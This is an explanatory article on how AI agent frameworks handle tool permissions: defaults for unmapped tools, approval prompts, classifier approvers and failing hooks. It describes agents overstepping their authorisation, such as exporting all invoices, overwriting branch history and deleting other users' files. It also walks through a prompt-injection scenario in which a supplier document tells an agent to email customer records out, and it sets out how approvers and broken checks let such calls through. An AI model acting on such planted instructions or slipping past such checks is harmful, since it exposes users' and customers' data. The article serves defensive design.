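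The agent gateway in SecureAuth's *Access Policies* has a similar arrangement. Without rules, it denies every request, but each new organisation starts with an "Allow all" rule that permits every request so that agents work immediately. SecureAuth tells customers to edit or delete this rule when they are ready to restrict access.

GitLab's documentation contradicts itself on tools that no rule covers. Its table of defaults requires approval for write and delete tools, but a later sentence sets any tool without a configured rule to "Always Allow". The later sentence matched the software, according to *Remove tool approval settings check, default to ask*, a proposed code change at GitLab. For customers with no rules, tools that write or delete could run without a prompt, because the fallback took its value from a separate approval setting that was off by default. It seems nobody had decided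 that deletions should run without approval.

The proposed change automatically allows only tools that read data held in GitLab, which the user can already see. All other tools need the user's approval, including those that read files on the user's machine, since those files may contain secrets. GitLab's rollout plan for `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance` describes almost the same default for sessions in code editors and on the command line: with no rules set, read-only tools run and all others need approval. GitLab has turned this on for a few test groups. For everyone else, the rules still don't apply to those sessions.

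Even so, this is a large change in a short time. According to GitLab, before version 19.1 of its platform, an agent approved to work in a project could use any of its tools, including destructive ones, without further review.

Docker Agent applies a category when no rule matches. It labels the call "safe" if it is a shell command on a list of safe ones or if the tool's annotations mark it as read-only. It labels known dangerous commands and tools annotated as destructive "destructive", and everything else "unknown". The session's safety mode then settles the matter:

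| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ask | ask | ask |
| balanced | allow | ask | ask |
| restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

If nobody chooses a mode, read-only tools run automatically and all others need the user's approval. But Docker lets an agent's author set a mode for users who haven't chosen one, and the author may set "autonomous". If someone downloads such an agent and starts it without any settings, every unmapped tool runs without asking for approval. Users can prevent this by choosing a mode in their own settings, which always takes precedence over the author's.

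Gemini CLI comes with built-in rules that generally allow reading tools and ask about writing ones. Google also shows how to write a low-priority rule that asks about every tool from every MCP server. The same method can give a single server its own default. If the small company already has a rule at priority 200 that allows the invoice lookup, it can add this one:

```toml
mcpName = "billing"
decision = "ask_user"
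priority = 10
```

The lookup still runs because its rule has the higher priority. Every other tool on the billing server, present or future, now needs approval, and tools elsewhere keep their own defaults. Setting a default for each server is better than setting one for the whole policy, because a company usually knows which servers require caution even when it doesn't know what tools they will add.

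### Why Claude Code's allow list doesn't exclude other tools

Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code can give it a list called allowed_tools. The name suggests that the agent may use these tools and no others. According to Anthropic, however, the list only approves calls in advance, and tools that aren't on it remain available. Suppose the company lists billing_get_invoice alone, writes no other rules, and the model calls billing_export_all. Claude Code goes through these steps:

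1. It runs any hooks, which can deny the call. The company has none.
2. It looks for a deny rule and finds none.
3. It looks for an ask rule and finds none.
4. It applies the permission mode. In the mode called bypassPermissions, it approves the call here. In the default mode and in dontAsk, it goes on.
5. It looks for an allow rule. The list contains only the invoice lookup, so nothing matches.
6. It passes the call to a function that the developer has supplied, which can ask a person. In dontAsk mode, it skips this step and denies the call.

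In bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code approves the call before reaching the allow list, which is step 5. A developer who puts only one reading tool on the list and turns on this mode, perhaps expecting a read-only agent that never prompts, gets an agent that can also write files and run shell commands.

Anthropic recommends combining the list with dontAsk for an agent that has to stay within limits. In that mode billing_export_all fails. Calls that never needed approval still run, including read-only shell commands, reading files in the working directory and starting helper agents, so the list doesn't cover everything the agent can do. To remove a built-in tool, the developer has to put it on a separate list, disallowed_tools.

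This design is sensible because most people add a tool to an allow list because they are tired of approving it, and they would be surprised to lose all their other tools as a result. But using "allow" for two purposes causes confusion. In Amazon's gateway, permitting one action leaves the rest forbidden, so an administrator who moves from there to Claude Code could easily assume that allowed_tools works the same way.

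### The argument for refusing

The classic argument for refusing comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. On this principle, a system starts with no access and lists the conditions for granting it. Applied to tools, their reasoning needs four premises:

1. Some tools will get too little thought.
2. If the policy wrongly refuses a tool, somebody soon notices and repairs it.
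3. If the policy wrongly allows a tool, nobody notices in normal use.
4. The unnoticed permission does more harm than the refusal.

People who write tool policies almost certainly overlook some tools. Saltzer and Schroeder expected such oversights in any large system, and agents' tools change more often than the files and programs they had in mind. Even APort, which specialises in mapping tools to policies, leaves out several.

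The default would matter much less if the set of tools never changed. An author could allow everything except the four dangerous tools, or forbid everything except the others, and both policies would treat every call the same way. They differ only when somebody has miscounted the tools or a new one arrives. So baeke.info's sample can work well when first written and become unsafe after an update, even if nobody changes the policy.

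A GitLab bug report supports the idea that people notice wrongful refusals. *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* describes a fault that left administrators' allow, ask and deny rules without effect in command-line and editor sessions. In the report's example for reproducing the fault, an administrator allows a tool that runs commands, but the user still gets a prompt. That prompt is easy to see, whereas an ignored deny rule would have produced no symptom until an agent used the tool. This is one incident, but it follows the pattern that Saltzer and Schroeder predicted.

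Agents weaken this premise. A person finds out when a program refuses to open a file they wanted, but when a harness refuses a tool call, the refusal goes to the model, which may use another tool, leave part of the task undone or mention the refusal halfway down a long answer. When Inspect hosts an outside agent, it withholds a rejected call from that agent and has the model respond again, so the agent receives only the replacement. Inspect's own log records the rejection, but a person reading the agent's output may not learn of it. Refusals are noticeable only if the harness reports them to someone, and that person must also be able to change the policy. An employee who sees that the office agent lacks a tool may have to wait a week for the administrator.

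GitLab's default is good evidence that wrongful permissions go unnoticed. A security review flagged the default as failing open, even though the settings page had been showing "Always allow" next to the writing and deleting tools. Users whose agents worked without interruption had little reason to check the page.

Some wrongful permissions come to light only after the harm is done, as when an agent deletes a database. An organisation could catch less obvious cases by logging every call and looking for tools it hadn't expected. Saltzer and Schroeder considered relying on records of a breach instead of preventing it, and found that few computer systems did so because it was hard to guarantee that anyone would discover the breach. A log might be enough if someone can undo everything the agent does, but it can't replace a refusal when a tool can send customers' records to another company.

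Whether an unnoticed permission does more harm than a refusal depends on the tool. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one should be reexamined, but there may be a good reason for it.

### The argument for allowing

According to the configuration file for APort's plugin, the allowUnmappedTools setting is true by default so that tools without a policy mapping can run, such as custom skills and those from ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill directory. No vendor could map these in advance, because users write them or download them from strangers. If the setting were false, the security plugin could block a skill that the owner had installed.

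APort also advertises "fail-closed defaults", which describes a different situation. The plugin denies a call if it can't find the passport file, and a separate setting called failClosed covers errors in the check. Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, has an add-on for Microsoft's toolkit that also handles errors separately. According to Strands Agents, the add-on denies a call when no policy matches and has its own setting for errors. An administrator who reads "fail-closed" in a product description should check whether it refers to calls that no policy matches or to errors in the check.

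For the owner whose skill doesn't work, the careful fix is to write a policy for the new skill, but it is quicker to set allowUnmappedTools back to true or uninstall the plugin. Uninstalling also removes the limits on messages, files and shell commands, which were working. If enough people uninstall it, a strict default leaves users less safe overall than a lax one would have. This worry is supported by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, which holds that people have to find a protection mechanism easy enough to use routinely and correctly.

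Vendors seem to expect users to lose patience with prompts and blocks. Docker Agent's approval prompt includes a key that switches the session to autonomous mode, so a user can stop the prompts as easily as answer one. SecureAuth offers an "Allow all" rule so that new customers don't start with a gateway that blocks everything. GitLab found that, under its new default, unattended command-line sessions stop at the first tool that needs approval. It introduced the default within its own organisation but delayed it for customers until a release that deals with the problem. These decisions reflect vendors' concerns and are only indirect evidence of how users behave.

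Commercial pressure can also favor stricter controls. GitLab's *UX Proposal* for tool permissions describes the lack of such controls as a meaningful barrier to adoption by enterprises, especially those that require people to oversee what agents write and delete. A vendor that blocks too little, for fear of losing hobbyists, may never sell to a bank.

The argument for allowing is most convincing when the user chose the tool, bears the risk and works where mistakes do little harm, such as in a test container. OpenCode V1's permissive defaults make some sense for a programmer whose files are under version control. The argument is much weaker for tools that a supplier can add without the user's knowledge, and for agents that handle other people's data. It also depends largely on refusals being hard to correct. If an authorized person can add one tool by its full name in a few seconds, there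 is less reason to switch off the whole policy.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. The figures are invented, and the units could be dollars. Let p be the chance that a call to an unmapped tool is harmful, H the damage a harmful call does, b the cost of blocking a useful call, and a the cost of interrupting someone to ask. Let m be the share of harmful calls that the approver lets through, and assume for now that the approver accepts every useful call. The expected cost of one call is then:

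- allow: p × H
- refuse: (1 − p) × b
- ask: a + m × p × H

With p = 0.01, b = 5 and a = 0.5, two values of H give very different results:

| Default | Cost when H = 2,000 | Cost when H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 20 | 1 |
| Refuse | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Ask | 0.5 + 20m | 0.5 + m |

When a harmful call does damage of 2,000, the expected loss from allowing is about four times that from refusing. Asking has a lower expected loss than refusing only if 0.5 + 20m is less than 4.95, so m, the share of harmful calls the approver misses, must be below about 0.22. The expected loss from asking is 2.5 if the approver misses one harmful call in ten, and 6.5 if they miss three in ten.

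When the damage H is only 100, allowing becomes better than refusing, because allowing gives a loss of 1 and refusing still gives 4.95. Asking is now better than refusing however careless the approver is, but it is better than allowing only if the approver catches more than half of the harmful calls. With these values of p and b, allowing and refusing give the same loss when H is 495.

Nobody knows p or H for an unmapped tool, because nobody has yet done the work of finding them out. Using the break-even point also requires implausible precision. With damage of 2,000, refusing is better than allowing if more than about one call in 400 is harmful. Before the agent has used the tool, an administrator would have to judge whether it causes harm once in 200 calls or once in 1,000.

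Uncertainty about the damage is generally a reason for caution. Suppose an agent gains ten unmapped tools. Nine can do damage of 100 and one can do damage of 20,000, but nobody knows which is which. The average is 2,090, so with p at 0.01 the expected damage from allowing a call is 20.9. Refusing loses less than that on average, even though allowing would be right for nine of the ten tools. An administrator who tried five of them at random would have an even chance of missing the dangerous one, and might conclude that the default was too strict.

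The value of p also depends on the default. If the only danger is that the model makes mistakes, p might be one in 100. But an attacker who knows that a framework runs unmapped tools can plant instructions naming those tools in a document, and p could be close to 1 for calls the model makes after reading it.

The loss from refusing useful calls depends on how quickly somebody fixes the policy. At 5 per refused call, the loss is 15 if the administrator adds a rule after three refusals, and 500 if the refusals continue through 100 calls. A strict default therefore suits an organisation that reviews its refusals and responds to them, but leads to larger losses in one that doesn't.

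The calculation can also include users who remove the policy. Say that a share q of them do so when it refuses an unmapped tool, and that they lose protection worth L from the policy's other rules. They also run the unmapped tool unchecked, at a cost of 20. Refusing now costs, on average:

(1 − q) × 4.95 + q × (20 + L)

If L is 100, this exceeds the expected loss from allowing once q is above about 0.13. So APort's choice would be right only if more than about one owner in eight would otherwise uninstall the plugin. A company that stops its employees from removing the policy can ignore the uninstall term, so it has good reason to use a stricter default than a product meant for individuals.

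### When nobody is there to ask

The low cost of asking assumes that someone is available to answer. If the approver takes an hour and the agent has to wait, a might rise from 0.5 to 5, and asking would then cost more than refusing even if the approver never made a mistake. In an unattended run there is no approver at all, and frameworks have to turn "ask" into something else:

| Framework | "Ask" in an unattended run |
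|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | deny |
| OpenCode V2 | reject, or approve if the user started it with --auto |
| Claude Code in dontAsk mode | deny |
| GitLab's command line, under the new default | the session stops |

Most of these amount to refusing, which is the safer way to resolve the conflict. The exception is OpenCode's --auto option, which approves every request that no deny rule covers. Under the same policy, an unmapped tool may therefore need a person's approval in an attended session but run without it in a scheduled one. Anyone who schedules an agent should check in advance how its "ask" rules will be handled when nobody is there to answer.

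Docker Agent's restricted mode is designed for unattended runs. If no rule matches a call, this mode denies it instead of asking, unless the call is labelled safe. Gemini CLI lets an administrator write rules that apply only to unattended sessions, so these sessions can have a separate default. For example, the default could allow a particular harmless tool and leave the others to fail.

Refusing a tool call in an unattended run can affect more than that call. When Inspect hosts an outside agent and rejects a call, it discards every other call in the same response, and the model has to propose them again. After three rejected responses in a row, Inspect ends that test case. This limit prevents a model from repeating a forbidden call forever, but a missing rule for one minor tool could also make the evaluator lose the whole run.

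### The three defaults applied to billing_export_all

Suppose first that the small company's framework allows unmapped tools. An employee asks the office agent what customers owe in total, and the agent calls billing_export_all, reads the file and answers within seconds. Nobody notices that the agent has a new ability. A week later, the agent opens a supplier's document with a hidden instruction to export all invoices and send them to an outside address, and it runs the export. If the company requires approval for mail_send, a person can still stop the email, but every customer's records are now in a file on the agent's machine or in the model's context, and a single approval would send them out.

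If the framework asks for approval, the employee who wanted the total will probably give it, which is reasonable. The employee whose agent was reading the supplier's document has more reason to be suspicious, since nothing in the task called for an export. But the prompt may show little more than the tool's name. It may not show that the file will hold every customer's invoices, and the supplier wrote any description that comes with it. The approver can judge whether an export fits the request much more easily than how much harm the tool could do.

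If the framework refuses, the hidden instruction fails, but so does the honest request for a total, unless the agent looks up the invoices one by one. The company loses little by this, because the agent's job is to answer questions about single invoices and it managed without the export tool before. But the damage from a leak could be far above 495, the level at which refusing becomes the better choice.

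For this tool and this agent, refusing is the best default, and asking is a good second choice while an employee is present. The company could still get the wrong result if it relied on labels. billing_export_all changes nothing in the billing system, so the supplier might honestly annotate it as read-only. Docker Agent would then label it safe and, unless a rule prevented it, run it without a prompt in every mode except strict, including the restricted mode meant to deny unfamiliar tools.

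The harness should also report the refusal to someone who can act on it. If it notifies the administrator that the agent tried to call billing_export_all, the administrator can check the supplier's documentation for what the file contains and where it goes, then write a rule for the tool by its full name. An ask rule would suit a company whose staff occasionally need totals, unless they can get them from the billing system's website, in which case a deny rule would be suitable.

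## Asking a person or a second model

An ask rule for billing_export_all leaves the decision to an employee or a second language model. The employee may be busy with something else, and if the agent runs at night, there may be nobody to answer the prompt. How much the rule protects the company depends on which person or model answers, what the prompt shows and how many prompts came before it.

### What the approver sees

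When Claude Code requests permission to run a project's tests, it shows the user a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command, npm test. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can say yes, say yes and not be asked again, switch to a mode in which a model reviews later calls, or say no. The user can add a comment to a plain yes or no. A refusal normally stops the turn unless it includes a comment, in which case the model receives the comment as the reason and continues.

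In UK AISI's Inspect, a human approver can approve the call, reject it or end the test. They can't correct the call, so they have to reject a refund with one wrong digit. By default, Inspect prints the tool's name and arguments, but the tool's developer can supply a clearer view, such as a script laid out over several lines or the text surrounding a proposed edit.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that some ask "Allow this action?" with no context at all. Even when the command is short, users can't always tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

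For mail_send, a useful approval prompt would show the recipient and the whole message. Knowing that the agent had just read a supplier's document would also help the reviewer, but a prompt about a single call seldom includes that.

### How "always" becomes a rule

A plain yes covers one call. Broader answers add permissions that last for the rest of the session or for all later sessions. If the user approves `npm test` and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the rule `npm test *`, which also covers the command with any options after it and normally applies to every future session in that repository. Approvals for editing files end with the session, although a shell command can often do more damage than an edit.

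A saved rule can also begin to permit more actions even if no one changes it. The command `npm test` runs whatever script is defined in the project's configuration file, so if the agent later edits that file, the old approval covers the new script.

In Gemini CLI, "Allow for all future sessions" applies to the mode the user is in and to every more permissive mode. An approval given in the default mode still applies when the user switches to automatic editing, but not in plan mode, which is meant for read-only research. An approval given in plan mode applies in every mode, because Google treats it as a deliberate choice to trust the tool globally.

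Suppose an employee approves the office agent's reply to one customer and chooses "always". If the harness saves a rule that allows mail_send by name, the agent can now send any text to any address, though the employee was thinking of one email. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's document later leads the agent to send an email, the employee won't be asked to approve it.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. According to the company, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as python, which allow nearly as much. Kapner and colleagues found far fewer broad rules in public repositories, presumably because people keep their most permissive rules in unpublished personal settings files.

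Some products avoid the problem by not saving approvals. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve one in advance. They concluded that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely inspect or control.

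### One email with nobody present

Suppose the office agent runs every night to remind customers about overdue invoices, and an administrator has set mail_send to "ask". At two in the morning, the agent proposes a reminder to one customer.

Gemini CLI's non-interactive mode and Claude Code's dontAsk mode both block the call, so the customer gets no reminder. In Claude Code, adding an allow rule wouldn't help unless the administrator also removed the ask rule, which takes precedence.

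Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent would pause for approval before sending an email in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode it sends the email without asking, even if a hidden instruction led the agent to write it. The person who chose Autonomous mode presumably didn't want the agent to wait, but someone else may have written the rule requiring approval.

A developer can also send the question to somebody who isn't at the keyboard. In applications built on Claude Code, developers can write a function called canUseTool to handle undecided calls. It could forward them to a phone, except in dontAsk mode. UK AISI suggests that a custom approver in Inspect could send requests to a remote system through a message queue. The agent then has to wait for an answer, and the delay matters far more during an outage than for a payment reminder.

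### Whether people catch harmful calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. Most of the calls were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presented for approval. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so this rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

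Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews calls in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

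The testers and the classifier made very different numbers of mistakes, but the testers rarely caught something the classifier missed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people might read prompts more carefully on a production system. But these caveats don't explain the effect of repetition as easily. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

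Reducing the number of prompts might therefore help. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but it did not measure whether people caught more harmful calls among the prompts that remained.

Some people turn approval prompts off. According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists automatic approval as a contributing factor in 80 of 290 reports involving agents and files, and uninformative prompts in 31.

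Better prompts and rules written in advance may not be enough, as Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient, amount or data involved. Yan compared three arrangements:

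| Arrangement | People | Actions beyond the task that they approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Write four rules first, then answer any prompts | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The people in the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" postponed the decision, and most of the actions that went beyond the task then ran because the same people approved them. For private data, "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

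Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Everybody in the third group who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't requested it. More worryingly, 17 of 23 approved reading private messages. The high approval rate in that group is hard to interpret, because its members saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about. But when every action was counted, the group blocked fewer unwanted ones.

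Yan's first group did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing about 60% of the actions beyond the task. The group had only 18 prompts, written in plain language, while the testers had to spot a dangerous command during coding work. Even so, the group allowed about 40% of the actions beyond the task, well above the 22% at which asking became worse than refusing in the earlier cost example.

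Yan suggests narrowing rules as the user answers. For instance, after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could propose a rule allowing that recipient and keep asking about new ones. That would suit mail_send much better than "always".

### A classifier as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to the classifier. It is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, unless the user or the organisation has chosen another. According to Anthropic, a proposed call goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

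1. Claude Code applies the allow, ask and deny rules. An ask rule still produces a prompt. Allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as Bash(python*), don't count in this mode.
2. It approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches and calls to MCP tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach.

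The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It doesn't receive tool results, where hidden instructions usually arrive, or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the short description that a human approver sees next to a command, because the agent writes that too.

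Suppose an employee asks the office agent what a customer owes, and a supplier's document tells the agent to email all invoices to an outside address. The classifier receives the employee's question and the proposed email, but not the document. The mismatch between the question and the email should be enough for it to block the call.

The missing results make it harder for the classifier to recognize legitimate emails. If the employee asks the agent to send a customer a reminder, the agent finds the address in an invoice and passes it to mail_send. The classifier gets the address but not the invoice, so it can't confirm that the address belongs to that customer.

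The classifier works in two stages to limit both cost and needless blocks. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block a call, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic reported these rates for an earlier version:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
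| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught. The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as giving more permission than they did. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

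Later tests by the safety company Apollo Research used synthetic attacks designed to get past the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the environment, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

An outside test on less obvious cases produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They used 128 tasks from a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* to test auto mode. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, a limit the request doesn't mention.

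| | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. The approvers had not been told the rule, so they could hardly enforce it. The user who made the request might have known it, which is an advantage of asking the user, provided that they read the prompt.

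Replacing the classifier with a stronger model didn't solve this. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error and changed what the agents proposed. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits included, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and a real user will forget some. But a line in the office agent's instructions such as "only email the customer the question is about" is easy to write and gives the classifier a specific limit to check actions against.

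Tool results also helped once the limits were stated. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same recorded actions, some of which cancelled a job identified only by a number. The models missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations when they couldn't see the earlier tool results, and 4% when they could. But supplying those results would also expose the classifier to any instructions hidden in them, a risk the study didn't test. As a compromise, the harness can supply a few facts that it has checked itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs git status and tells the classifier whether there is any.

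Codex had a different weakness, which was that its approver allowed some actions it had rated as poorly authorised. The approver rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible. A company that wants its limits to hold for small actions too needs an approver that refuses unauthorised actions regardless of risk.

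Users can also add limits while they work. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier checks the conversation for the ban each time, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule can't be lost this way. To approve a blocked action, the user generally has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite.

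### After repeated refusals

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This protects against a classifier that keeps blocking legitimate work, but it also lets an agent that persists with a harmful action eventually ask a person to approve it, and people approve 97% of ordinary prompts. They may well take a prompt more seriously after several blocks, but Anthropic hasn't published figures on that.

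In an unattended run there is usually nobody to ask. Anthropic's original design ended the run at this point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. This saves the rest of a long job but also gives a compromised agent more attempts. Whoever schedules the run should therefore check the log for repeated blocks.

### Chains of approvers

Inspect lets an evaluator combine rules, models and people in a chain. Each approver can approve a call, modify its arguments, reject it, end the test, or escalate it to the next approver. UK AISI's example starts with a list of permitted shell commands and passes doubtful ones to a person. A chain for the office agent's emails could have three links, the first two being functions that the company writes:

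```yaml
approvers:
  - name: company/recipient_rules
    tools: "mail_send"
  - name: company/request_check
    tools: "mail_send"
  - name: human
    tools: "*"
```

The first function approves emails to the company's own staff, rejects those to blocked addresses and escalates the rest. The second uses a model to check whether the email fits the employee's request. It approves clear matches, rejects clear mismatches and escalates anything uncertain. A person decides on the few remaining emails and on all calls to other tools.

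A model that screens an agent's actions before a person reviews them needs to be able to reject actions itself. In Yan's second group, the model could only allow an action or escalate it to the participant. It escalated all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants still approved 46% of them.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that the loss could be even larger. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through. If it had escalated the other 937 to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, another 800 would have run. People who see only suspicious calls might be more alert, but a company can avoid relying on that by blocking the calls that the model classifies as dangerous with high confidence.

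For the nightly reminders, the company would also have to replace the human approver at the end of the chain, since nobody is there to answer. It could use Inspect's automatic approver, set to reject, which would block uncertain emails so that an employee could send them in the morning.

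## When the check itself fails

Suppose the small company enforces its $50 refund limit with a script that the harness runs before each refund, and somebody moves the script's folder. The company still has a rule for billing_refund, but the harness can't check whether a given refund satisfies it.

Vendors use "fail closed" both for refusing a call when the check fails and for refusing a tool that no rule covers, but a single product can treat the two cases differently. According to GitLab, a tool with no rule at any level runs without a prompt, but if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. APort's plugin has a separate setting for each case, and both are on by default. The failClosed setting blocks a call when the check breaks, and allowUnmappedTools lets unmapped tools run.

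The two choices combine into four arrangements:

| | If the check breaks, the call runs | If the check breaks, the call fails |
|---|---|---|
| If no rule matches, the call runs | Protects only against calls that a working rule forbids | Also protects during outages and against people who can break the check, but new tools run |
| If no rule matches, the call fails | Also protects against new tools, but a broken check can let through a harmful call to a permitted tool | Protects against new tools and broken checks, but either one can stop useful work |

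GitLab and APort's plugin belong in the top right cell. Inspect belongs in the bottom right because it rejects calls that match no policy entry and calls it can't display properly to an approver. Claude Code can be in either left-hand cell because, by default, a crashed hook doesn't block anything. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code would refuse billing_export_all, but it would let a $4,000 refund through if billing_refund is on the allow list and the script that enforces the $50 limit has crashed.

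An administrator can fix a missing rule by writing one, but that won't repair a broken check, so the log should distinguish the two. CapFence, a small open-source project, blocks calls when its policy file is missing but reports the decision as "default_deny". An administrator could easily take that to mean that no rule matched, and add rules to a file that the program never opened.

### When the checking program doesn't answer

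If a proxy between an agent and its tools crashes, the agent's calls can't get through, even if nobody planned for the failure. PolicyLayer, which sells such a proxy for MCP servers, says that the agent can't reach the server at all after a crash, while an error in evaluating one call denies only that call.

If the harness instead consults a separate service, its developers must decide what happens when no reply comes. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes a client library that catches the network error and returns a denial itself, so the tool never starts. CapFence's *Failure Behavior* specifies that a malformed policy produces a denial, but a failed approval lookup may raise an error that the calling program "must treat as blocked". If that program only logs the error and continues, the call would run.

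Claude Code's hooks show how much the outcome can depend on the way a check breaks. Anthropic uses exit code 2, a number that a program returns when it finishes, as the signal to block a call. With the usual settings on macOS or Linux, a shell script that should check refunds gives these results:

| What goes wrong | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| The script's path is wrong | continues to the ordinary rules |
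| The script crashes with exit code 1 | continues to the ordinary rules |
| The script hangs until its time limit, normally ten minutes | continues to the ordinary rules |
| The script has a Bash syntax error | blocked |

The last result is an accident. The community guide *7 Common Hook Mistakes*, by yurukusa, explains that Bash also returns 2 for a syntax error. If a hook with such an error covers every tool, Claude can't read the script to find the mistake.

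Hooks that never start are harder to notice. Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, a vendor's blog post, describes a bug report in which a space in a project's path stopped eleven hooks from starting. They missed 6,865 invocations in one session, and the tool calls went ahead. Claude Code puts an error notice in the transcript when this happens, but somebody has to read the transcript to see it.

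Since version 2.1.295, setting a hook's onFailure to "block" makes Claude Code block the call if the hook can't start, times out, returns an unexpected exit code or prints invalid output. The setting is available for hooks that run scripts or make web requests. It isn't available for hooks that call a tool on an MCP server, so the agent's call continues if that server is down. To test a hook, Anthropic suggests configuring it before creating its script and asking Claude to run a harmless command. If the command runs, the hook fails open.

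This test is especially worthwhile on Windows. Without Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell that comes with Git for Windows, some failed hooks block the call even when nobody has set onFailure. Once Claude Code finds Git Bash, those failures no longer block the call, so installing an unrelated program can weaken the policy.

### Rule files that the harness ignores

An administrator's policies for Gemini CLI go in a system folder. On Linux and macOS, the root account must own the folder, and no other account may be able to write to it. Google says that Gemini CLI ignores the policies in the folder if it fails this check. This is a sound precaution, because anyone who could write to the folder could give themselves permissions that override every user's rules, but it also removes the administrator's bans.

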